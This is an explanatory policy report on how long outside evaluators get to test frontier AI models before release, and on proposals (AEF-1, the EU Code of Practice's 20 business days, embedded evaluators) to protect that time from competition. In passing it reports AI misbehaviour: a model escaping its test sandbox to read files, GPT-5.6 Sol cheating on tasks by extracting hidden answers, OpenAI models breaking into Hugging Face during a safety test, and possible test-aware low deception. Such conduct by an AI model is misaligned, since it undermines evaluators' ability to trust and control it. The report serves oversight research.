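# Proposals to protect pre-deployment AI testing time from competitive pressure

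## Testing before release and why competition shortens it

Pre-deployment testing checks a new AI model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it to customers or the public. It matters most for frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Laws define these models by computing power, company size or test results. Testers want to know whether such a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks, or mislead the people supervising it. Finding out takes weeks, during which a rival may release its model first. Governments, researchers and some developers have therefore proposed rules and promises to protect testing time.

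### From the end of training to release

Developers begin testing a model before its training ends, by saving copies as training proceeds (checkpoints, or snapshots) and testing several of them. They describe the tests and results in a system card, a document published with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, covers tests that Anthropic ran mostly in-house. Automated tests gave the model tasks in virology and in exploiting software flaws. Specialists in biological and chemical defence "red-teamed" the model, which means they tried to get dangerous help from it, and they rated the results. In another exercise, five biologists working with AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, so that graders could see whether generalists with the model's help could match specialists. Much of the biology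 work used a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model can do.

Developers also give external evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research or a government institute, access to their models. The access window is the time between when evaluators receive a model and when it is released. One of Anthropic's outside partners caught one of the company's models exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment for tests, to read files outside it.

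Problems found in testing lead to fixes, which then need testing themselves. The Financial Times (2023) reported that Andrew White, a chemist on OpenAI's red team for GPT-4, got the model to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon and to find a place to make it, and that his finding let OpenAI block such answers before the wider release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a cycle in which testers look for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), engineers repair what they find, regression tests check that the old jailbreaks no longer work, and another round of automated attacks looks for new ones.

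The company then decides whether to release the model. Anthropic bases its final risk judgement on the version it intends to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots, with outside testers' results as one input. Those testers have little leverage if they want another two weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

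### Why testing takes weeks

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, sets out three tiers of testing with rough durations. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual probing and some expert red-teaming. A large jump in ability calls for full red-teaming and perhaps trials with human volunteers, which can take several more weeks. A model that needed all three tiers in turn would take a month or longer to test, and the most capable models are the most likely to need all three.

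Part of the time goes into building the tests. New ones are needed because a benchmark no longer separates models once they all score 95%. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, told Axios that building it would require information about unpublished software flaws, which costs $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Scores also mean little without a human baseline. For one of Anthropic's biology tests, the firm Dyno Therapeutics had collected results from 57 human participants since 2018. When a new model raises a new question, there may be no time to build a test for it. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

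Drawing out a model's full ability, which testers call elicitation, takes even longer. Testers vary the prompts, train the model further on the task, break its safeguards, and give it software that lets it browse, run code and retry. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", with methods that transfer poorly from one model to the next. Poor elicitation usually makes a model look weaker than it is, so a test that stops early tends to understate the model's risks.

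The results then need interpreting. METR (2026) estimated the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The model cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 if they were discarded, and more than 270 if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and more computing power would not have settled which to believe.

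*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts the practical threshold for testing at about three weeks. With less time, evaluators mostly find obvious vulnerabilities, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. The paper also notes that longer windows tie up developers' staff and may delay a release, and that the model may change so much in the meantime that evaluators end up having tested a different one. Deeper access can make up for some lost time, since a tester who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers needs fewer samples. When several evaluators share one connection with a usage cap, they can do less testing in the same period.

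In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight sources, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months and that its dangerous abilities came to light only after two. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient, that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. At least one tester, METR, had more time, and says its work on o3, the model then awaiting release, took about three weeks.

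Some evaluators now doubt that safeguards should focus on the release date. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal testing, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models did break into the company Hugging Face during a safety test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer continuously, with access like an employee's. This is a good argument against relying on pre-release testing alone, but a weaker one against protecting time for it, because release is still when outsiders can start to misuse the model.

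### Two developers, four weeks or one

Suppose two developers finish training similar models on the same day, and each can test for four weeks or for one. The payoffs here are fictional and in tens of millions of dollars. If both test for four weeks and release together, each earns 10. A developer that releases three weeks before the other takes business worth 5 from it. Shorter testing also makes an accident more likely. The expected cost is 2 to the developer that shortened its testing and 1 to its rival, because an accident puts customers off the whole industry.

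The developer that cuts testing alone therefore gets 10 + 5 − 2 = 13, and the patient one gets 10 − 5 − 1 = 4. If both cut, neither gains a lead and each gets 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. Both would prefer the 10 they each get if neither cuts. But each developer does better by 3 if it cuts, whatever its rival does. It gets 13 instead of 10 if the rival is patient, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival also cuts. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to the wider 2026 debate about slowing AI development. The calculation leaves out the public, which could bear much of the harm from an accident.

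A developer that expected to lose 6 instead of 2 from an accident would be worse off if it cut testing, so it would test for four weeks even without a rule. The case for intervention depends on the belief that real developers gain more from a lead than they expect to lose from a bad release.

| Situation | Rival tests four weeks: payoff from testing four | Rival tests four weeks: payoff from testing one | Rival tests one week: payoff from testing four | Rival tests one week: payoff from testing one |
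|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 13 | 4 | 7 |
| Legal minimum, expected fine of 4 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Mutual promise, breach visible at once | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Disclosure, buyers withhold 2 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Disclosure, buyers withhold 4 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

A legal minimum of four weeks would fine a developer that tests for only one. With a fine of 8 and an even chance of detection, the expected penalty is 4, more than the 3 a developer gains by cutting its testing to one week, so each developer does better to test for four. With a fine of 5 at the same odds, the expected penalty is only 2.5, so developers would still cut. Coverage matters as much as the size of the fine. If the law covers only one developer, perhaps because the other is abroad or below a size threshold, the exempt developer cuts its testing and the covered one gets 4, less than the 7 it would get with no law.

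A mutual promise not to cut testing short works because each developer can respond to a breach by cutting its own testing. If the rival sees the breach at once and does the same, the cheat gets 7 instead of 13. If the rival finds out only after release, the cheat gets 13 once, and both developers then get 7 on every later model. Keeping the promise is still the better choice if a developer values each release at least half as much as the one before it. That threshold rises to two-thirds if rivals catch only half of all breaches, and with no verification the promise has no effect. A developer convinced that its rival will cut testing anyway also does better to cut its own.

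Disclosure leaves both choices legal and relies on how others react to the published testing time. Suppose cautious buyers, such as banks, withhold 2 from any developer that reports a single week. Each developer still does better by cutting, by 11 to 10 if its rival tests fully and by 5 to 4 if its rival cuts. Both therefore cut and end up with 5, less than they got under secrecy. Behaviour changes only once buyers withhold more than 3. Disclosure may do more good indirectly, by giving regulators evidence for a fine and rivals a way to check a promise.

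### A race with many teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a harsher contest, in which *n* teams race to build powerful AI and only the first to finish counts. Each team draws a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, then picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

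The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its choice alone. When no team knows any capability, including its own, lowering *s* by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. Lowering *s* also adds a risk of disaster, ε/*n*, in the races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety once μ reaches *en*. For μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two wholly hostile teams (*e* = 1), 80% with five such teams, and zero with two teams at half that enmity.

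Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk of disaster. For two wholly hostile teams and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk when no team knows any team's capability, one in three when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when all teams know each other's capabilities as well. In that last case, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. When enmity and μ are both low, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Adding teams raises the risk in most settings, but not when capabilities are private and μ is high.

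This result is not a case against publishing testing times, because the harmful knowledge in the model concerns capability (*c*), while testing time is closer to safety (*s*). But system cards contain information about both, and a developer that learns from a rival's card how thin its own lead is has one more reason to hurry. The model also leaves out a lot. Real developers release one AI system after another, slower developers keep customers, and safety has more than one dimension, so the model is better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size. The remedies Armstrong and colleagues suggest include merging teams, building trust, and agreements that move everyone away from the equilibrium.

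### Four kinds of measure

Proposals to protect testing time mostly take one of four forms. Some set a minimum testing period, in law or in a code of conduct. Others give government testers access to a model before customers have it. A third kind is a non-undercutting agreement, in which developers promise not to gain an advantage by testing less than each other. The fourth is a law or standard that requires developers to disclose how long testing took.

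A "30-day testing window" can be either a minimum, which gives testers at least 30 days, or a maximum, which gives them at most 30 days before the developer may release the model. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI can use to show they meet the AI Act, uses minimum wording, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

If a tester gets a worrying result on day 29, a 30-day minimum makes the developer wait one more day. The developer may choose to wait longer, but it has to only if the rule also ties release to the results. Under a 30-day maximum, the tester has one day left to persuade anybody, and may never have reached day 29, because a maximum alone allows a one-week test. In the two-developer example, a four-week minimum penalizes the one-week choice, while a four-week maximum leaves the top row of the table unchanged.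 A maximum protects the developer from a reviewer who never finishes, and developers may not accept a review without one. A rule can also do both, by making the developer wait a fixed number of days and then leaving it free to release. The strength of that rule depends on what the tester is allowed to do on the last day.

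## The time outside evaluators ask for and the time they get

In December 2025, a group of outside evaluators published a standard, AEF-1, which states that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to evaluate a substantially new system. That is four weeks, but most of the access windows on public record are closer to one. The three-week difference is the same as the one between the patient developer and the hasty one in the earlier example, although outside access is only one part of a developer's testing.

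### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is largely the testers' own account of what they need. Conrad Stosz and 25 co-authors wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organizations that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The co-authors include Elizabeth Barnes of METR, Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

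Under AEF-1, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess whichever property of the system they are examining. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, that can include the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), facts about the training data, the developer's own test results and any weaknesses the developer already knows of. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), evaluators should be able to do so too.

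SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, co-developed AEF-1 and has adopted it, including its independence conditions, for all its assessments. It sometimes takes money from developers to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

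*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these conditions are too weak. It objects that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator must disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer but is not expressly barred from being controlled by that competitor. The objection most relevant to testing time is that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. An evaluator that complains about a five-day window may not get a window for the next model. Lawrence Chan had the same worry about staying on companies' good side.

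AEF-1 also does little to guarantee evaluators enough time. It qualifies its 20-day figure with "often" and "substantially novel", and although an evaluator can adopt the standard alone, only the developer can grant the time. The evaluator can, however, publish the shortfall. SecureBio reports how long it had access and, if that was too short, the likely effect on its judgement of the risk. In April 2026, four months after AEF-1 appeared, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days, six of them business days.

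### What fits into one week and into four

*Expanding External Access* defines sufficient access at three levels. Each level specifies how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much information they get about it, and how long they have.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning, including on versions without safety training | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
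| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities behind its answers | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

The time hardly varies between the levels. A minor update would get the same four weeks as a model with much greater abilities, which is hard to justify. AEF-1 more sensibly limits its figure to substantially new systems. The paper took its 20 days from the EU's Code of Practice, which contained the number five months before AEF-1 did, and Aidan Homewood co-wrote both the paper and AEF-1. So the agreement between the three documents is weaker evidence than it looks.

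In under a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have, which are public benchmarks, stock prompts, and automated tasks of the kind AISI finishes in a few days. With up to three weeks, they can add some red-teaming. With more than 20 business days, they can write and debug tests for the specific model, repeat the ones that failed, and sample the model often enough to narrow the margin of error. AL3 would also let them attack the model through its internals, which can expose abilities that don't appear in its answers. When the paper appeared in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried attacking a closed commercial model this way.

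The durations AISI gave in 2024 provide some separate support for the four-week figure. Automated tests and manual probing together would take 10 to 20 business days, before any full red-teaming or trials with volunteers began. These durations suggest that four weeks is enough to test a model fairly thoroughly if it raises a few concerns, but not if it raises many.

*Expanding External Access* bases its 20-day figure on published work and expert discussions, not on an experiment. It does not compare what one team finds in the same model after one week and after four. It also assumes that staffing stays constant, so that a longer window always means more hours of expert work.

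### The windows on record

miclchen collected the access times that developers and evaluators had made public up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, drawing on system cards and METR's reports, and miclchen spot-checked it. The table below converts the main entries to business days, counting weekdays and ignoring public holidays. The count includes the first day of access and leaves out the day of release.

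| Model and release | Evaluator | Time on record | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 10 July to release on 7 August | 20, of which 15 testing |
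| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 22 September to release on 29 September | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
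| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 24 January to release on 5 February | 8 at most |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Department of Commerce's AI testing body. Nine of the 13 entries are six business days or fewer, and only the one for GPT-5 reaches 20.

Even GPT-5, the best case in the table, reaches 20 business days only on a generous count. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model 20 business days later, on 7 August. But METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, its 17th business day, and describes the evaluation as three weeks of work, or 15 business days. It is unclear whether METR still had access in the last few days before release.

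The "days" in the o3 entry could be working days or calendar days. OpenAI's 15 days match METR's three weeks if OpenAI was counting working days. If it was counting calendar days, METR had only 10 or 11 working days. If a rule doesn't specify which kind it means, evaluators can end up with a third less time than intended.

The table covers only models for which someone published a duration, so it may not be typical of the industry. Nearly all the entries are for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro says only that outside testers had "a number of weeks". Some older testing periods were much longer than any in the table. OpenAI's red-teamers began work on snapshots of GPT-4o in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its release on 13 May, though OpenAI did not say how long each person had access. Outside testers can therefore get long access, at least when it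 starts on unfinished versions of a model.

METR had one week to test OpenAI's GPT-4.5, three for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which arguably needed less time because it built on the GPT-5 line. At Anthropic, testing windows stayed at about a week. The company's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the outside testing as done at "fairly short notice" and with "very rapid turnaround".

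### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Evaluators who get less time usually produce less thorough reports. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or scheme against their developers, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. It received a first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Apollo had at most eight business days before Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, and it has indicated that it tested for less time than those dates suggest.

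Apollo's questions are hard to answer with existing tests. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 the previous autumn, it raised the concern that the model's low rates of deception might partly reflect an awareness of being tested. Running the same tests for longer does not settle that. Someone has to design a test that the model does not recognize, or find another way to tell whether it would behave as well outside a test.

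UK AISI examined Opus 4.6 in three working days, and CAISI had a week. How much time an evaluator needs depends heavily on whether its existing tests still work. It is unclear whether 20 business days would have been enough for Apollo. But Apollo's decision not to report was more informative than a weak report would have been, because readers of the system card could see that a planned check was missing. The decision had no publicly known effect on the release date.

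### Why developers keep windows short

Developers have reasons besides competition to keep testing windows short. Each outside test takes staff time to set up secure access, negotiate terms and answer questions, and the people with the right experience are often busy preparing the release. Deeper access also brings security risks. A tester who sees a model's output probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and notes on how to get around its safeguards would be valuable to an attacker.

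The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, argued for flexibility in a 2025 report on third-party assessments. Its members choose the timing and depth of outside tests according to the model's risk and the assessor's qualifications. For a model far from any danger threshold, a targeted check of the developer's own results may be enough, while a full replication takes a lot of time and computing power. The Forum also noted that few organizations can do this work well, and that reviews of test design are most useful early, while the design can still change.

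Frequent releases make a fixed four-week testing window even harder to sustain. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 73 days apart. A window of 20 business days takes 28 calendar days, or 38% of that interval. If three developers kept to the same pace, an evaluator with a single team would need 84 days of testing every 73 days, so it would have to expand or skip some models.

Some of these burdens are smaller than they look. Standard contracts reduce negotiation, and a single contact person at the developer can handle most questions. *Expanding External Access* argues that AL2 is already feasible, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing safeguards, such as controlled interfaces and non-disclosure agreements, can probably handle the rest. Developers have offered fine-tuning and output probabilities before. A long testing window delays a release only if it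 starts late. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 ran alongside OpenAI's own preparations, as the red-teaming of GPT-4o did. The Forum's argument for matching effort to risk is sound, but it leaves the developer to judge the risk, which an outside evaluator is partly there to check.

### Whether days are the right unit

An evaluator who starts early has to test an unfinished model. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI has said that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to its final models, but an outsider can't easily confirm this. If a rule only sets a minimum number of days, a developer can comply by handing over an early version and then training it for another month. SecureBio asks for snapshots as close as possible to the version customers will get, and for versions without safety filters. A rule could give evaluators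 several weeks with an early checkpoint and then a few days to repeat the main tests on the final model. Most automated tests would fit into those few days.

Small updates need less time, but someone has to decide what counts as small. Version numbers are a poor guide, and an evaluator may not know that a model is substantially new until it has tested it. AISI's tiers offer one way around this, since a worrying result in the quick tests leads to longer ones. Access could work the same way, with a default window of a week or two that lengthens if the quick tests find something worrying. But quick tests may miss what longer ones would have found, and AISI treats how much they miss as an open question.

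Staff numbers also matter, since two testers working for 20 days put in the same 40 person-days as eight working for five. Microsoft's AI Red Team put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 over several weeks, though Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and so hardly an independent tester. One week of full-time work by that team would come to more than 350 person-days. But more people can't shorten every step, because a tester has to see one result before designing the next experiment, and new hires need time to learn the tools. A large team with little time is best at running many known tests in parallel, but Apollo had a different kind of difficulty with Opus 4.6.

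Deeper access saves some time too. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to a question 1% of the time. An evaluator who can only read answers and asks 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and needs about 300 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities can find the 1% with a single query. The saving is smaller for long answers because a model can word them in countless ways. Developers can also save evaluators time by sharing information. For GPT-5, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which took METR much less time than checking those results itself.

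*Expanding External Access* doubts that deeper access and more staff can make up for much lost testing time. Some faults, such as a hidden backdoor, are very hard to find from a model's answers alone, however much documentation the evaluator has. Deeper access also takes time to use, and nobody will get through a long file on training data in a five-day window. Access and staff can therefore make up for some lost days, mainly those that would have been spent on repetitive work, but they do much less to reduce the time it takes to invent a test or understand a strange result.

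Measuring testing time in days has a practical advantage because outsiders can check it. Start and release dates are hard to dispute, while the depth of access or the number of experts at work is much easier to exaggerate. A minimum number of days is therefore a reasonable requirement, provided that it also specifies which version the evaluator gets and when the testing period ends. The end date matters because a developer needs time to act on what evaluators find. Only three full business days separated METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 from the model's release.

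Charnock and colleagues propose embedding evaluators within developers, where they would not have to wait for a testing window. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, with periodic reviews as a stopgap where continuous work is not yet feasible. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting such evaluators in September 2026. That month the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called on all frontier developers to do the same. Under its conditions, developers would neither own nor govern the evaluators, and no payment would depend on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the commitments but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

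The first two trials support both the hope and the warning. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks (about 15 working days) attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

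## The European Union's 20 business days

Of the documents that give 20 business days as a reasonable time for testing, only the EU's Code of Practice is backed by a regulator. The figure is in an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published on 10 July 2025. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for risks that arise from the most advanced abilities and could affect the whole EU market. Every signatory must assess at least these four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

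### What the appendix asks for

Appendix 3.4 requires developers to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and on how new the test method is. As an example, the appendix states that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and test methods. Appendix 3.5 applies the same standard to independent external evaluators, requiring developers to give them adequate time "pursuant to Appendix 3.4".

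The words "for example" and "most" give developers a lot of discretion. A developer that gave evaluators 12 days could argue that the risk was narrow, or that the tests already existed and needed little design work. The 20 days also include preparation and reporting, and the appendix does not require evaluators to have the model throughout. An outside group could spend two weeks preparing tests for a model it had not yet received, one week testing it and one week writing up the results. The developer could call that 20 business days, although the group had access for only five. According to one of its recitals, the Code should be read in a way that serves its purpose of reducing risk, which weighs against counting the days this way.

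Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means whatever developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. If every developer allowed one week, a developer could try to argue that one week was best practice. But under another recital, developers will often need at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* based its three access levels on these three grades and set a minimum of 20 business days for each, so on that reading a developer cannot justify a shorter test by choosing the lowest grade.

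The Code does more about models that change after testing. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the earlier risk assessment, for example through further training, the developer must repeat the assessment before customers get the new version. The developer decides whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment.

### When a developer can skip outside evaluation

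A developer does not need external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use this exemption, the developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference in its design, abilities or safeguards that suggests a material increase in risk. The new model must also score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The developer checks these conditions separately for each risk, so a model could need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for biology. The reference model must either have been through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out, and the developer must know it in detail.

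This exception suits small updates, but the developer itself runs the quick tests used to decide whether slower ones are necessary. It must show the regulator that the exception is justified and still assess the model before release, although it can reuse earlier work that remains valid.

The other exception is for developers that looked for qualified evaluators early and could not appoint any. It matters in practice because qualified evaluators are scarce. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Running the call and then the testing would take 40 business days, or eight weeks, so a developer doing this would have to start looking well before the model was finished. If the search fails, the developer can go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it has to treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

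### From the AI Act to a fine

The duty to test comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks. The article does not set a number of days for testing. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

Developers that sign the Code to show compliance with Article 55 get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Code creates no binding obligations of its own. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signatories still face some legal risk.

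A developer that does not sign the Code has the same duty under Article 55 and must show by other adequate means that it complies. It could defend a ten-day test if it persuaded the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, that ten days were enough. The AI Office would probably compare that with the Code's 20 days. But testing for less than 20 days is not an offence in itself, even for signatories. To fine a developer over a short test, the AI Office would have to conclude that the developer had not evaluated its model properly, and the short testing time would be one piece of evidence.

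These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Maltese data protection regulator, in IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, require changes, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.

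The EU's maximum fine is high enough to deter most companies from cutting their testing if they think they are likely to be fined. A fine for short testing alone does not look likely, because the developer could dispute both what counted towards the 20 days and whether the example applied to its model.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without changing any of these dates. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says lawmakers fast-tracked it to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that those rules, which cover uses such as hiring and credit assessment, now start in 2027 and 2028, and that the Omnibus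 expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The AI Office received its powers over general-purpose models as originally scheduled.

### What the AI Office learns, and when

Under the Act and the Code, a signatory has to send the AI Office several documents around the time of a release.

| When | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's computing threshold, or of the developer learning that it will | Notice under Article 52 of the Act |
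| Within five business days of the developer approving its safety framework, which it must do within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release | The framework, which describes how the developer assesses and reduces risks |
| By the day of release | A Model Report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards |
| Up to 15 business days after release | The full Model Report, if the developer has sent an interim one and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith |
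| Within five business days of approving an update, and at least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | An updated Model Report |

The Model Report has to describe the access and other resources that internal teams and external evaluators received, and Appendix 3.4 counts time among these resources. The developer can instead arrange for the evaluators to send this information themselves. The report must also include any available reports from the external evaluators and explain whether their input affected the decision to release. The AI Office should therefore find out if an evaluator had only five days. But the interim report needs to include only the reasons for going ahead with the release and any major changes in the wider risk landscape, so the AI Office may not get the details about testing until three weeks after customers get the model.

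After 20 business days, the developer can decide whether to release the model without waiting for the AI Office's approval. Samwald and colleagues allow release only if the developer judges the risks acceptable, and that judgement has to include a safety margin for problems such as tests that understated the model's abilities. A worrying result on the nineteenth day should therefore delay the release, but only if the developer agrees that it is worrying. The Code sets no maximum window, so the developer and its evaluators can keep testing for as long as the developer is willing.

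Evaluators who run out of time may be able to continue after release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and to the versions of those models with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt. Signatories can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. They also promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators who follow the rules. But a developer could arguably keep that promise and still not invite a critical evaluator to test its next model.

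### Drafting and signatures

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They went through three drafts and missed the original May 2025 publication date. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained no key performance indicators (numerical targets for checking compliance) and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. That may be why the 20 days appear as an example instead of a target. The final text gives no reason for choosing 20 days over 10 or 30.

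In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafting chairs said they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it, and warned that the fixed computing threshold might soon cover more. Four weeks of testing is a modest burden for the largest developers but could be a heavy one for a start-up. Two of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, have since joined Charnock and colleagues in proposing embedded evaluators.

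The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so the 20 days also apply to it. However, it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. xAI publicly supported the safety chapter but called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach.

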